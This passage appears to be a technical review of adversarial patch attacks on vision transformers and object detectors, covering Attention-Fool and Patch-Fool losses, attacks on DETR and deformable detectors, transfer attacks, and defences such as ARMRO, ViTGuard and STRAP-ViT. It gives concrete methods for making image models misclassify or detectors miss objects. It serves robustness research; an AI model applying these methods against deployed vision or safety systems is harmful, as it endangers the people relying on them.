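| −5 | 0.003% | 0.00003 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| +5 | 43% | 0.245 |
| +10 | 99.1% | 0.009 |
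| +15 | 99.994% | 0.00006 |

The derivative peaks at 0.25, when the key has half the attention, and is tiny when the key has almost none or almost all of it. An attacker who extrapolated from the derivative at the starting point would expect raising the logit by 10 to increase the weight from 0.5% to about 6%, but the weight actually rises to 99%. The problem is worse if the query already gives nearly all its attention to another key, because the patch's weight then starts far below 0.5%.

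The logit q·k/√d has no flat regions, because its gradient with respect to the key is q/√d, whatever the other keys are. The gradient of the attention weight a is the same vector multiplied by a(1 − a).

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured the gap between a query's largest and second-largest logit in a trained ViT-B. The gap reached about 40 in the first layer, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of −104 rounds to zero, so a gap that large makes the softmax's gradient zero. When they scaled the logits down while computing attacks on an adversarially trained transformer, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. The softmax therefore weakens ordinary attacks, but only by about three points in this test, which used small changes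 across the whole image.

The widest gaps occur in the last layer, where Lovisotto and colleagues also found the largest gradient ratios. The two can coexist because large logits go with long query and key vectors, which steepen the gradient in any head whose softmax is not saturated. However, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* that leaving out attention gradients produces perturbations that transfer better to other models.

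### When one key can attract every query

Small gradients would make little difference to an attacker if the attention weights were hard to change anyway. Lovisotto and colleagues studied how hard they are to change, using synthetic tokens that each have d features drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Each token's query is the token multiplied by −w, and its key is the token multiplied by w. The attacker controls one token and may change each of its features by at most ε. The attack succeeds if, for at least 95% of the queries, that token's key receives at least 99% of the attention.

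Their attack subtracts ε from every feature of the token. The ε it needs falls as the weights get larger (higher w), as the number of dimensions d grows, and as the inputs move further from zero (higher μ). A short calculation shows why. The attack changes the logit between query j and the attacked key by

Δzⱼ = (w²ε / √d) · Σₘ xⱼₘ

where the sum runs over the d features of token j. This sum is dμ on average and varies by about √d from token to token, so the average logit rises by w²εμ√d. With w = 2, μ = 1 and d = 64, a shift of 0.31 in each feature, less than a third of its standard deviation, raises the average logit by 10. With μ = 0 the sum is negative as often as it is positive, and the shift repels as many queries as it attracts.

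Lovisotto and colleagues explain the role of μ geometrically. When μ is large, the queries and keys form two clusters some distance apart, so a key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to all the queries at once. But attention depends on dot products, so the calculation suggests that the queries only need to point in roughly the same direction, and that the distance between the clusters is not essential.

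Trained transformers seem to meet all three conditions. The base models have 64 dimensions per head. The normalisation step before each attention layer adds a learned offset, so the inputs are not centred on zero, and many implementations add further offsets to the queries and keys. To judge the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query matrix by the transposed key matrix and computed the product's largest singular value, which is the most the product can stretch any vector. In the first layer this was 0.8 for a randomly initialised base model, 61 for a trained ViT-B and 175 for a trained DeiT-B. In the sixth layer it was 1.2 for the randomly initialised model, 4.8 for ViT-B and 28.7 for DeiT-B.

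Large singular values make capture possible, but they do not predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six reported layers, yet it was much more robust. Lovisotto and colleagues link the robustness of DeiT models to their generally smaller gradient ratios in late layers. If they are right, some of that robustness may come from the difficulty of optimising a patch against these models, and a better optimiser could reduce it.

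### The losses

Let i* be the token of the grid patch that the attacker overwrites. For head h in layer l, the Attention-Fool loss is the average logit between all n queries and that token's key:

L(h, l) = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ*(h, l), where Bⱼᵢ is the logit between query j and key i

The attacker maximises this. Its gradient with respect to the key is the mean query divided by √d, so each step tends to move the key in the direction the queries share. All queries count equally in this gradient. In the Patch-Fool loss, which adds up attention weights, each query's contribution is multiplied by a(1 − a), so queries whose attention weight a on the patch is currently near zero contribute almost nothing.

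A network has many heads, and nobody knows beforehand which are the most vulnerable. Averaging the loss over all of them could lead to many small gains in places where capturing a few heads completely would do more harm. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum:

L_all = log Σₗ Σₕ exp L(h, l)

The gradient of this expression gives more weight to heads where the attack is already working well. If one head has a loss of 3 and another a loss of 0, the first gets 95% of the combined gradient.

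Before computing B, the attack divides the queries in each head by their average length, and the keys by theirs. This gives the vectors in different heads similar lengths, so that the heads' losses are comparable. Without this step, ViT-B kept 81.6% robust accuracy under the combined attack, against 3.1% under cross-entropy alone and 85.0% with no patch. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this failure to differences in scale between heads. Raw logits, which can reach the hundreds, may also overwhelm the cross-entropy.

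The choice of a smooth maximum matters less. Plain averages over heads and layers gave 0.1% on ViT-B and 17.5% on DeiT-B, against 0.1% and 19.3% for the smooth maximum. This is unsurprising after normalisation, because two vectors of length 1 in a 64-dimensional head have a logit between −1/8 and 1/8. The exponentials of these logits are nearly equal, so the smooth maximum behaves like an average until the patch's key becomes much longer than the rest. A hard maximum, which attacks only the best head at each step, did badly, leaving 45.5% on ViT-B.

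A second version of the loss considers only one query, that of the class token:

L*(h, l) = B_cls,ᵢ*(h, l)

The label is predicted from the class token, so diverting that token's attention should be the most direct way to change the prediction. The attack combines heads and layers as before. In both versions, the attacker adds the attention term to the ordinary cross-entropy and maximises the sum.

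### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 adversarial patch that exactly covered the grid patch in the top left corner. They optimised each patch with 250 steps of PGD, starting from random pixels, with a step size that began at 8/255 and shrank towards zero. In half of the runs they added momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, each scaled to length 1. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Models marked 384 take images of 384 × 384 pixels, and the patch covers 0.17% of each image.

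| Model | No patch | Cross-entropy | With class-token loss | Cross-entropy, momentum | With all-query loss, momentum | With class-token loss, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
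| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | n/a | 49.0 | n/a | n/a |

With momentum, the class-token loss lowers ViT-B's accuracy from 3.1% to 0.1% and ViT-B-384's from 13.2% to 1.9%. It lowers DeiT-B's accuracy only from 16.8% to 13.1%, and the attack on DeiT-B is slightly weaker with the all-query loss than with cross-entropy alone.

Momentum accounts for much of the improvement over plain PGD. On both ViT-B models, adding momentum to the ordinary loss lowers accuracy about as much as adding the class-token loss without momentum. On the DeiT models, momentum lowers accuracy far more than the attention term does. Tests with ordinary patch attacks therefore overestimated robustness partly because the attacks did not target attention and partly because they were poorly optimised. The attention term helps most clearly on ViT-B-384, where it lowers accuracy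 11 points further than momentum alone.

With the patch in the corner, all the transformers in the table are less robust than ResNet-50, which keeps 49.0%. Lovisotto and colleagues caution that a patch in the centre could affect a convolutional network more, and their appendix confirms this. ResNet-50 kept only 31.1% against a central patch optimised with momentum. The transformers changed little, with ViT-B keeping 0.2% and DeiT-B 11.7% under the class-token loss. DeiT-B-384 kept at least 42.3% under every version of the central attack, more than ResNet-50, although the patch covered a third as much of its image. The claim that transformers are weaker therefore holds only for the models that take images of the same size as ResNet-50.

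Smaller patches also lowered accuracy considerably. A 12 × 12 patch reduced it to 6.3% on ViT-B and 39.2% on DeiT-B, and an 8 × 8 patch, with a quarter of the pixels of a grid patch, reduced it to 50.1% and 65.3%.

Targeting the attention of a single layer can easily make an attack weaker than using cross-entropy alone. On ViT-B, cross-entropy alone left 3.1% accuracy. Adding an attention term that targeted only the first layer left 0.0%, but targeting only the second left 39.1%. Targeting any one of layers 9 to 12 left about 1%. On DeiT-B, no single layer did better than cross-entropy alone. Attracting attention to the patch is evidently not harmful in itself, and doing so in an unhelpful layer interferes with optimising the patch to change the label.

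The attention losses also helped little when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. With momentum, the class-token loss raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B, and lowered it slightly on three of the other four transformers. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy and attention terms need different weights in targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy towards zero, so it has less and less influence on the sum, whereas an untargeted attack can raise it without limit.

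If small gradients are the obstacle, an attack that uses no gradients might avoid it. One such attack, Patch-RS, changes the patch at random and keeps the changes that help. It was much weaker than even plain PGD, leaving accuracy at 49.8% on ViT-B and 57.3% on DeiT-B.

### Comparison with the Patch-Fool loss

The clearest test of the argument about gradients is to swap one attention loss for the other and keep everything else the same. Lovisotto and colleagues used the Patch-Fool loss, but fixed the patch in the top left corner instead of choosing its position by attention, and replaced the Adam optimiser with PGD with a momentum of 0.9.

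| Loss (corner patch, PGD with momentum) | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.1% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 16.8% |
| Patch-Fool loss | 17.5% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 52.9% |
| Cross-entropy and class-token logits | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 13.1% |

The logit loss gives the strongest attack on every model. Adding the Patch-Fool loss makes the attack much weaker than cross-entropy with no attention term. Small gradients alone can't explain this, because a term with negligible gradients would leave the attack about as strong as cross-entropy.

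A more likely cause is conflict between the two parts of the loss. The 52.9% for DeiT-B is much closer to the 63.46% that Fu and colleagues got without removing conflicting gradients than to the 18.95% of their full attack. Lovisotto and colleagues list only the two changes described above, which implies they kept the conflict removal, but their formula for the Patch-Fool loss doesn't include it. Even if they kept it, Fu and colleagues had tuned it for Adam. The comparison shows that the logit loss is the better choice under PGD in a fixed position, but it doesn't establish that the complete Patch-Fool attack is this weak.

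*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacked an object detector with an objective based on attention alone, so no second loss could conflict with it. The attack ran for ten steps of PGD and could change every pixel by up to 8/255. One version tried to spread each query's attention evenly over the image, and another tried to reverse the ranking of the keys. The detector scored 42.1 out of 100 on clean images. Attacking the logits lowered the score to 0.97 with even spreading and 1.28 with reversed ranking, while attacking the weights after the softmax lowered it to 7.96 and 7.45. Logits are clearly the better target within ten steps, but more steps might narrow the gap, since a weak gradient can slow an attack without stopping it.

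### Object detection with DETR

DETR is a transformer that finds and labels the objects in a picture. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. First, a convolutional network (the backbone) turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which serve as tokens. An encoder then passes information between these tokens through self-attention. Finally, a decoder starts from learned vectors called object queries, each standing for a possible object. It uses attention to update them with information from the encoder's output, and produces boxes and labels.

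Lovisotto and colleagues adapted Attention-Fool to DETR, which has no class token, so they used the all-query loss. They applied it only to the first encoder layer, where they expected the transition from the convolutional backbone to be especially fragile because the backbone produces large values. They also replaced the smooth maximum over heads with a hard maximum. The attack is meant to make the detector classify everything as background and miss the objects.

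Attention-Fool was tested on four versions of DETR, using 100 photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. The versions use ResNet-50 (R50) or ResNet-101 (R101) as the backbone, with or without a modification, DC5, that doubles the resolution of the token grid. The adversarial patch sat near the top left corner and covered less than 0.64% of the image. The loss targeted one token out of at least 625, or at least 2,500 with DC5. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps.

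The measure is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many objects the detector finds and on how accurately it places and labels them. Boxes that lay more than half under the patch did not count, so the score reflects damage elsewhere in the picture. These are the results for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels:

| Model | No patch | Standard loss | Both losses | Attention loss only |
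|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

Optimising a patch only to draw attention to one token in the first layer usually does more damage than optimising it to attack the detector's output directly. On R101, the attention loss lowers the score to 2.05, against 31.76 with the standard loss. Across four models and three patch sizes, the attention loss alone beat the standard loss in nine of twelve cases and was almost level in two. It was clearly worse only on DC5-R50 with a 48 × 48 patch, where the score was 32.60, against 27.69 with the standard loss. Using both losses together beat the standard loss in all twelve cases.

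The gains are much larger than on classifiers, and the gradient analysis only partly explains why. The ratio of the attention term to the value term is about 0.2 in DETR's first encoder layer, higher than in the inner layers, so an ordinary attack's gradient reflects the attention weights more there. The task probably matters too. A patch can change a classifier's single label by feeding false evidence to the class token through the patch's values. To suppress objects all over an image, a distant patch has to influence many tokens at once, which it can do through attention.

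Lovisotto and colleagues also tested how much of the damage comes through the targeted token. The backbone's filters overlap, so a patch in the image alters several neighbouring tokens. They replaced only the targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image. On R101 with the 64 × 64 patch, this raised the score under the attention-only attack to 50.71, close to the 54.41 of the unpatched image. Under the standard attack, the score was 33.35 after the same replacement. The attention-only attack therefore works almost entirely through one token, while the standard attack spreads its effect over several. Because the replacement restores both the token's key and its value, it can't separate the effect of the attention the token attracts from that of the content it passes on.

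Wang and colleagues argue against trying to attract every query, because object and background tokens have such different features that one patch cannot easily attract both. In the terms of the synthetic experiment, the queries would share less of a common direction. Their own attack places the patch on an object and raises the attention between the patch and tokens inside that object's box. It increased attention on the object 4.8 times as much as on the background, compared with 1.3 times for the Patch-Fool loss. They didn't test Attention-Fool, whose patch suppresses objects even when it is far from them, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. A loss that concentrates on object tokens may still be more efficient.

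### Detectors without a key shared by all queries

Lovisotto and colleagues limited their claims to dot-product attention and expected other mechanisms to be less vulnerable. Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which a learned function of the query produces a few positions in the image, for example four, and a weight for each. The layer then combines the features at those positions only. Queries are not compared with keys, so there is no key shared by all queries that an attacker could move towards the query cluster.

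Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, confirmed that the older approach fails against a deformable version of DETR. Their attack, based mainly on Attention-Fool with elements of Patch-Fool, did not reduce precision effectively even with their largest patches. They then attacked the positions that queries read from, optimising the patch to minimise the squared distance between those positions and a location the attacker chooses. In the most elaborate version, one patch steers the queries towards a second patch, which carries the pattern that causes the error. This brought average precision to 0% with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. The evaluation used only 40 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

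Jayasundara and colleagues also broke deformable attention, with faint changes to the whole image. Their attack on the attention weights lowered the score of DINO-Swin-L, a large deformable detector, from 56.8 to 1.44, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 56.2. The attack introduces no token that collects the attention, and the most damaging variant on the original DETR spread attention evenly. An attacker can therefore disable a detector by scattering its attention as well as by drawing it to one token. The scattered attention may not cause all of the damage, though, because any perturbation that changes the logits also changes the features from which the network computes its values.

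## What a damaged patch does inside the transformer

Lovisotto and colleagues could undo most of an attention-only attack on DETR by restoring one token, but this restored the token's key and its value together. The errors could therefore come from the attention that a damaged patch attracts or from the content it passes on. For a single attention head, some algebra separates the two. If stars mark quantities computed on the clean image, an attack changes the output for token i by

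oᵢ − oᵢ* = Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ*) vⱼ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ* (vⱼ − vⱼ*)

The first sum is the attention term and the second is the value term. The same split appeared in the gradient analysis for very small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size. In the first layer, an attack on grid patch k alters only one value, so for every other token the value term is Aᵢₖ* (vₖ − vₖ*). At a typical clean attention weight of 0.5%, this term is small because the normalisation before the attention layer limits the length of vₖ. The attention term also contains the new value, multiplied by the extra attention it receives. Large damage at this stage therefore usually requires the patch both to draw extra attention and to have a harmful value.

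A direct test of whether captured attention causes the error would leave the patch in the image but fix every attention weight at what it was for the unpatched image. If this restored the correct label, captured attention would be part of the cause. Any remaining errors would have come through the value vectors. The experiments below are less controlled, and several change keys and values at once.

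### Natural corruption and adversarial change

Gu and colleagues damaged grid patches either with natural corruption, such as noise or blur, or with adversarial changes optimised over 10,000 steps. Natural corruption fooled DeiT less often than it fooled ResNets of similar size, while adversarial patches fooled DeiT more often. The loss of the original pixels can't explain this difference, since both kinds of damage destroy them.

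The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack. An adversarial patch covering one grid patch fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the rate was 24.9% for DeiT-S against 7.4% for ResNet-50, and 32.3% for DeiT-Ti against 15.4% for ResNet-18. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on the transformers, averaging 65 on DeiT-Ti against 342 on ResNet-18, and 294 on DeiT-S against 455 on ResNet-50.

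DeiT-Ti did worse than ResNet-18 even when each pixel in the patch could change by only about eight grey levels (11.2% versus 2.9%). This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' findings but conflicts with the Mild Patch-Fool results, in which DeiT-S resisted faint changes to one patch better than ResNet-50. The models differ, but the claim that transformers are weaker only against strong changes looks doubtful.

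The attention maps suggest why natural corruption and adversarial patches have opposite effects. DeiT pays little attention to a naturally corrupted patch, so little of its content reaches the class token. An adversarial patch draws attention, and in the analysis by Gu and colleagues its attention weight comes close to 1 while all the others come close to 0. A convolutional network's filters are fixed, so neither the network nor an attacker can change the weight of a corrupted region in this way.

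Such maps show that captured attention accompanies the errors, but not that it causes them. Gu and colleagues went further by training a range of other architectures and attacking them in the same way. All the convolutional networks were more robust than the ViT models. LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell between them. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as a ResNet. Joshi and colleagues had found something similar, but the models they compared had been trained differently from one another.

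Swin transformers, whose tokens attend only within local windows, were as robust as convolutional networks. In the PGD test by Fu and colleagues, however, Swin-T was less robust than DeiT-S. Attention across the whole image may therefore help against a faint change spread over all tokens but hurt when the attacker fully controls one token. This comparison is indirect because the architectures also differ in other ways.

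### Position and alignment with the grid

Patches near the centre of the image did the most harm to ResNet-18, while the fooling rate on DeiT-Ti was similar wherever the patch sat. ImageNet photographs usually show the main object in the middle, so this pattern could have come from the images rather than the networks. Gu and colleagues checked this with two selected sets of images, one with the objects in the corners and one with the objects exactly in the centre. The ResNet was still most vulnerable in the centre when the objects were in the corners, and DeiT was still about equally vulnerable everywhere when the objects were in the centre. A patch doesn't have to cover or touch the object to mislead a transformer, as one would expect if it acts through long-range attention.

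They then computed a patch for one position, moved it, and measured the fooling rate again without further optimisation.

| Shift | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.22% | 2.54% | 0.06% | 0.27% |
| 16 pixels along one axis | 0.46% | 29.15% | 0.31% | 8.43% |
| 32 pixels along one axis | 0.56% | 18.19% | 0.48% | 4.26% |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.49% | 21.23% | 0.35% | 4.97% |

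An adversarial patch that moves by one pixel loses nearly all its effect, even though fifteen sixteenths of its area is still inside the original grid patch. This is probably because the learned matrix that turns pixels into tokens has a separate weight for each place within a grid patch, so a one-pixel shift pairs almost every pixel value with the wrong weight. A shift of exactly 16 pixels restores the pairing, and the token then differs from the original only in its position vector.

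Gu and colleagues attribute the result to attention, which an aligned patch can still attract. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others, because alignment preserves the token's value as well as its key. Gu and colleagues also call the aligned patches "highly effective", which is fair for DeiT-Ti but not for DeiT-S, where moving the adversarial patch by one grid patch cuts the fooling rate from 61.5% to 8.4%. The further decline at 32 pixels matches Fu and colleagues' finding that moved perturbations mainly harm neighbouring positions. Patches hardly transferred to other images or models, whether aligned or not.

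An attacker does not have to align the patch with the grid. Gu and colleagues also placed the patch at random and optimised it for that position, even if it straddled several grid patches. The fooling rate on DeiT-S fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%, and the transformers remained more vulnerable than the ResNets. Alignment gives the attacker full control of one token, but partial control of several is nearly as useful if the optimiser accounts for the offset.

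### Smoothing the attention

If captured attention causes the errors, spreading the attention more evenly should prevent some of them. Gu and colleagues divided every attention logit B by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Bᵢⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(Bᵢₘ / T)

They tried temperatures up to 1.3, which is a mild change. If a query's other 196 logits are equal, a patch whose logit is 5 higher gets 43% of the attention at T = 1 and 19% at T = 1.3. If its logit is 10 higher, its share falls only from 99% to 92%, and if it is 15 higher, the share stays above 99%. Smoothing therefore reduces a patch's share substantially only when the patch doesn't already receive nearly all the attention.

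Smoothing lowered the fooling rate on both DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues plotted the recovery but gave no number for it. Smoothing also helped LeViT but made almost no difference to Swin. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, although Swin had less room to improve.

Of the interventions discussed here, smoothing comes closest to the direct test. It leaves the patch in the image and does not change the patch's key or value in the first layer, so any correct label it restores is due to the change in how the network distributes attention. Captured attention is therefore part of the cause. The remaining errors are harder to interpret. Some may arise through the values, but a patch that still holds 92% of a query's attention could also produce them.

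The mathematical argument that Gu and colleagues give for smoothing can't show how much damage smoothing would fail to prevent. They describe the damage to a token as the difference between two weighted sums, one with the attacked weights and one with the clean weights. Both sums use the same tokens from the previous layer, so the formula includes only the attention term and leaves out the value term.

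An attacker can easily compensate for smoothing used as a defence. If they know that T is 1.3, they can recover the original attention weights by making the logits 1.3 times as large. Smaller logits may even make the attack easier to optimise, because they move the softmax away from the range where its gradients vanish. Jain and Dutta scaled logits down for this reason to strengthen their attack.

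### The layers in which patches act

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, studied attention-based patches that cover 1% to 3% of an image and reduce accuracy to 0%. They found that these patches are active in only a few layers, then become "lazy" as the network keeps updating its attention. Sun and colleagues say the active layers are typically the middle ones.

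Once other tokens have absorbed a patch's content, the patch can do harm without receiving more attention. This fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that attention scores from late layers are a poor guide to where to place a patch. Reducing attention to the patch in a late layer would then be too late, because the remaining damage would come through the values of tokens that the attacker never touched.

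The defence that Liu and colleagues built on this finding, ARMRO, looks for grid patches with unusually high attention scores in the active layers. It then masks them in the input with the image's average value, a cruder repair than repainting them, and correctly detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. Sun and colleagues tested it independently on a base-size ViT with four of its 196 grid patches under attack. Without a defence, Patch-Fool lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.9% to 7.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Attention-Fool did slightly more damage. With ARMRO, the fooling rates were between 3.9% and 9.8%. (Sun and colleagues define ARMRO's rate as the share of adversarial examples classified correctly, but they treat lower rates as better, so they must mean the share classified wrongly.)

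High attention is evidently a good sign of where these patches are. But masking them removes both their keys and their values, so the recovered labels show only that the damage started in those patches. The two attacks are also designed to maximise attention, which makes them easy to find for a detector that looks for it. An attacker who knew about ARMRO could target layers that it doesn't monitor. On ViT-B, Attention-Fool worked well when it targeted only the first layer or any one of the last four, so a patch attack doesn't have to target the middle layers.

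ViTGuard, the detector that Sun and colleagues proposed, offers a different view of the layers. To compare the class token's attention before and after reconstruction, it combines layers by a method called attention rollout:

Ãₗ = (½Aₗ + ½I) Ãₗ₋₁

Here Aₗ is the attention map of layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that bypasses attention. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this measure separated Patch-Fool images from clean ones almost perfectly in every layer except the first.

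For that dataset, Sun and colleagues took their features from the second layer. Their score is the probability that an attacked image looks more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention scored 0.994 against Patch-Fool and 0.992 against Attention-Fool, while the content of the class token scored 0.780 and 0.757. The attention has clearly changed by this layer, but the class token gives a much weaker signal. A patch that acts by capturing attention should change the attention first in this way. The result is consistent with the finding about lazy patches, because rollout multiplies the maps of all earlier layers and so carries an early disturbance into every later one.

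The ranking reversed on DeiT, where attention scored 0.896 against Patch-Fool and the class token scored 0.998. Attention was the weaker signal on DeiT against all four attacks tested, including those without patches, so the reversal may be due more to the detector than to how patches work.

Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which changed the whole image while keeping the attention and class-token differences small in every layer. On CIFAR-100, it fooled the undefended classifier on 55.8% of images. It still succeeded undetected on 24.3% when the detector was set to raise false alarms on 1% of clean images, and on 6.7% when the false-alarm rate was 5%. Nearly half of the successful attacks therefore escaped detection at the stricter limit on false alarms, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack failed. An attacker who can alter every token can evidently cause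 errors without a conspicuous change in attention. This test doesn't show whether a patch attacker, who has fewer ways to keep those differences small, could do the same.

In *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied patches that work on many images. They found that early-layer tokens and the network's attention strongly influence the label. Their defence restricts how much attention tokens can receive.

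### Finding and transforming suspicious tokens

The defence in *STRAP-ViT* looks for tokens with unusual contents and scrambles them before the first attention layer, without retraining the transformer. It assumes that tokens overlapping an adversarial patch have different statistics from other tokens.

To score a token, the method applies a softmax to its channels (the numbers in the vector), which turns them into a probability distribution p. It compares p with a reference q, the average distribution at the same position over a set of clean images. The score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

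s = √( H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q) ), where H(p) = −Σ p log p

H is the entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out and low when it is concentrated. The score is zero if p and q are identical and rises to about 0.83 if they don't overlap. The method selects tokens whose score exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean images, or the K tokens with the highest scores, with K between 2 and 8.

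It then applies one, two or three of the following operations to each selected token, in random order:

- a projection that limits the size of the vector
- a linear map that shrinks the vector, plus a constant shift
- a softmax over the channels

This gives 15 possible sequences, and the settings of each operation can vary too. The randomness is meant to stop an attacker from preparing a patch for one known transformation. But one permitted form of projection only shortens the vector, and the normalisation before the first attention layer cancels any change in length. If the method draws that operation alone, the patch's key and value in the first layer are unchanged.

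The tests used patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues, by LaVAN, and by GDPA, which generates patches with a neural network. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the accuracies were:

| Attack and patch size | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Brown and colleagues, 40 × 40 | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Brown and colleagues, 50 × 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN, 40 × 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
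| LaVAN, 50 × 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA, 40 × 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA, 50 × 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

The defence recovered almost all the lost accuracy. It did about as well on Caltech-101, a smaller image collection, and with DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without labels. The best earlier defence in the comparison kept 74.3% accuracy against 40 × 40 patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, about four points less than this defence.

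Some of the other figures are unreliable. The results for the RP2 attack with two, three and four patches per image are identical to the GDPA results for 40 × 40, 45 × 45 and 50 × 50 patches, with and without the defence. Only the five-patch result is new, and there the defence raised accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%. One top-five accuracy for DINOv2 is given as 100.3%, which is impossible.

*STRAP-ViT* also doesn't fully explain why transforming so few tokens is enough. It recommends transforming enough tokens to cover at least half of the adversarial patch and gives K = 2 as an example. But two grid patches contain 512 pixels, which is at most 32% of a 40 × 40 adversarial patch and 20% of a 50 × 50 one. A 40 × 40 adversarial patch overlaps at least nine grid patches, so at least seven of those tokens would not be transformed. Either the threshold selects more tokens than K, or these attacks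 fail when only a small part of the adversarial patch is missing.

The transformation changes a token's query, key and value together, so the recovery, like ARMRO's masking, is weak evidence about the role of attention. None of the attacks tested maximises attention, although *STRAP-ViT* describes attention hijack as the way patches cause harm. Testing against Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool would have matched that description better.

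The developers briefly tested an attacker who knew the defence. They optimised a patch while keeping its divergence below the highest value among the clean image's own tokens, and they included all the transformations in the optimisation. Accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline, a larger loss than any single-patch attack in the table caused. They don't break this result down by model, patch size or number of optimisation steps, so the attack's strength is hard to judge.

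The attack may also have been weaker than necessary because every token in the patch had to look normal. If the defence transforms only the K most unusual tokens, an attacker could make K tokens stand out as decoys and put the pattern that fools the model in the rest of the patch.

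## Patches that transfer between models, survive printing and mislead robots

Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool need the target model's weights, and both write the patch into the image file at an exact position. In tests by Gu and colleagues, moving a patch by one pixel removed nearly all its effect. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a wall usually doesn't have the weights and can't control the patch's position in the image that precisely. They have to compute the patch on another model, and it has to work wherever it appears in the camera's image.

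### Dropping attention gradients to improve transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim. Wei and colleagues designed an early attack of this kind for vision transformers in 2021. Their attack treats the image as a set of grid patches, but it isn't an adversarial patch attack because it makes faint changes to the whole image, of at most 16 grey levels per pixel.

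Pay No Attention, one part of the method, changes only the gradient calculation. The network still recomputes its attention weights for the perturbed image at every step, but the method treats them as constants when calculating the gradient, which leaves only each attention head's value term.

To test this, they split the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and let gradients through the attention weights in every combination of groups. The more groups they let gradients through, the less often the perturbations fooled other models. The success rate was 29.92% with gradients passing through all groups and 42.47% with gradients blocked in all of them. Their ablation table gives 26.97% for what appears to be the same unmodified attack, so the gain from blocking gradients through all groups is between 12 and 16 points.

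The other part, PatchOut, perturbs a random subset of grid patches at each step:

maximise J(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y) + λ‖δ‖₂, with no entry of δ larger than ε

J is the cross-entropy loss of the surrogate f, and the mask M is 1 on 130 randomly chosen grid patches and 0 on the other 66. The second term, with λ = 0.1, rewards a perturbation δ that is large overall. A perturbation that works only when all its pieces are present probably depends on details of the surrogate. Because the chosen patches keep changing, each piece has to be useful in many combinations.

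The table shows how often perturbations computed on ViT-B/16 fooled other models.

| Attack | Other transformers | CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26.97% | 10.63% | 5.50% |
| Random subsets only | 34.92% | 12.55% | 7.07% |
| Size term only | 37.79% | 16.55% | 10.00% |
| No attention gradients only | 42.47% | 18.75% | 10.97% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% | 23.87% |

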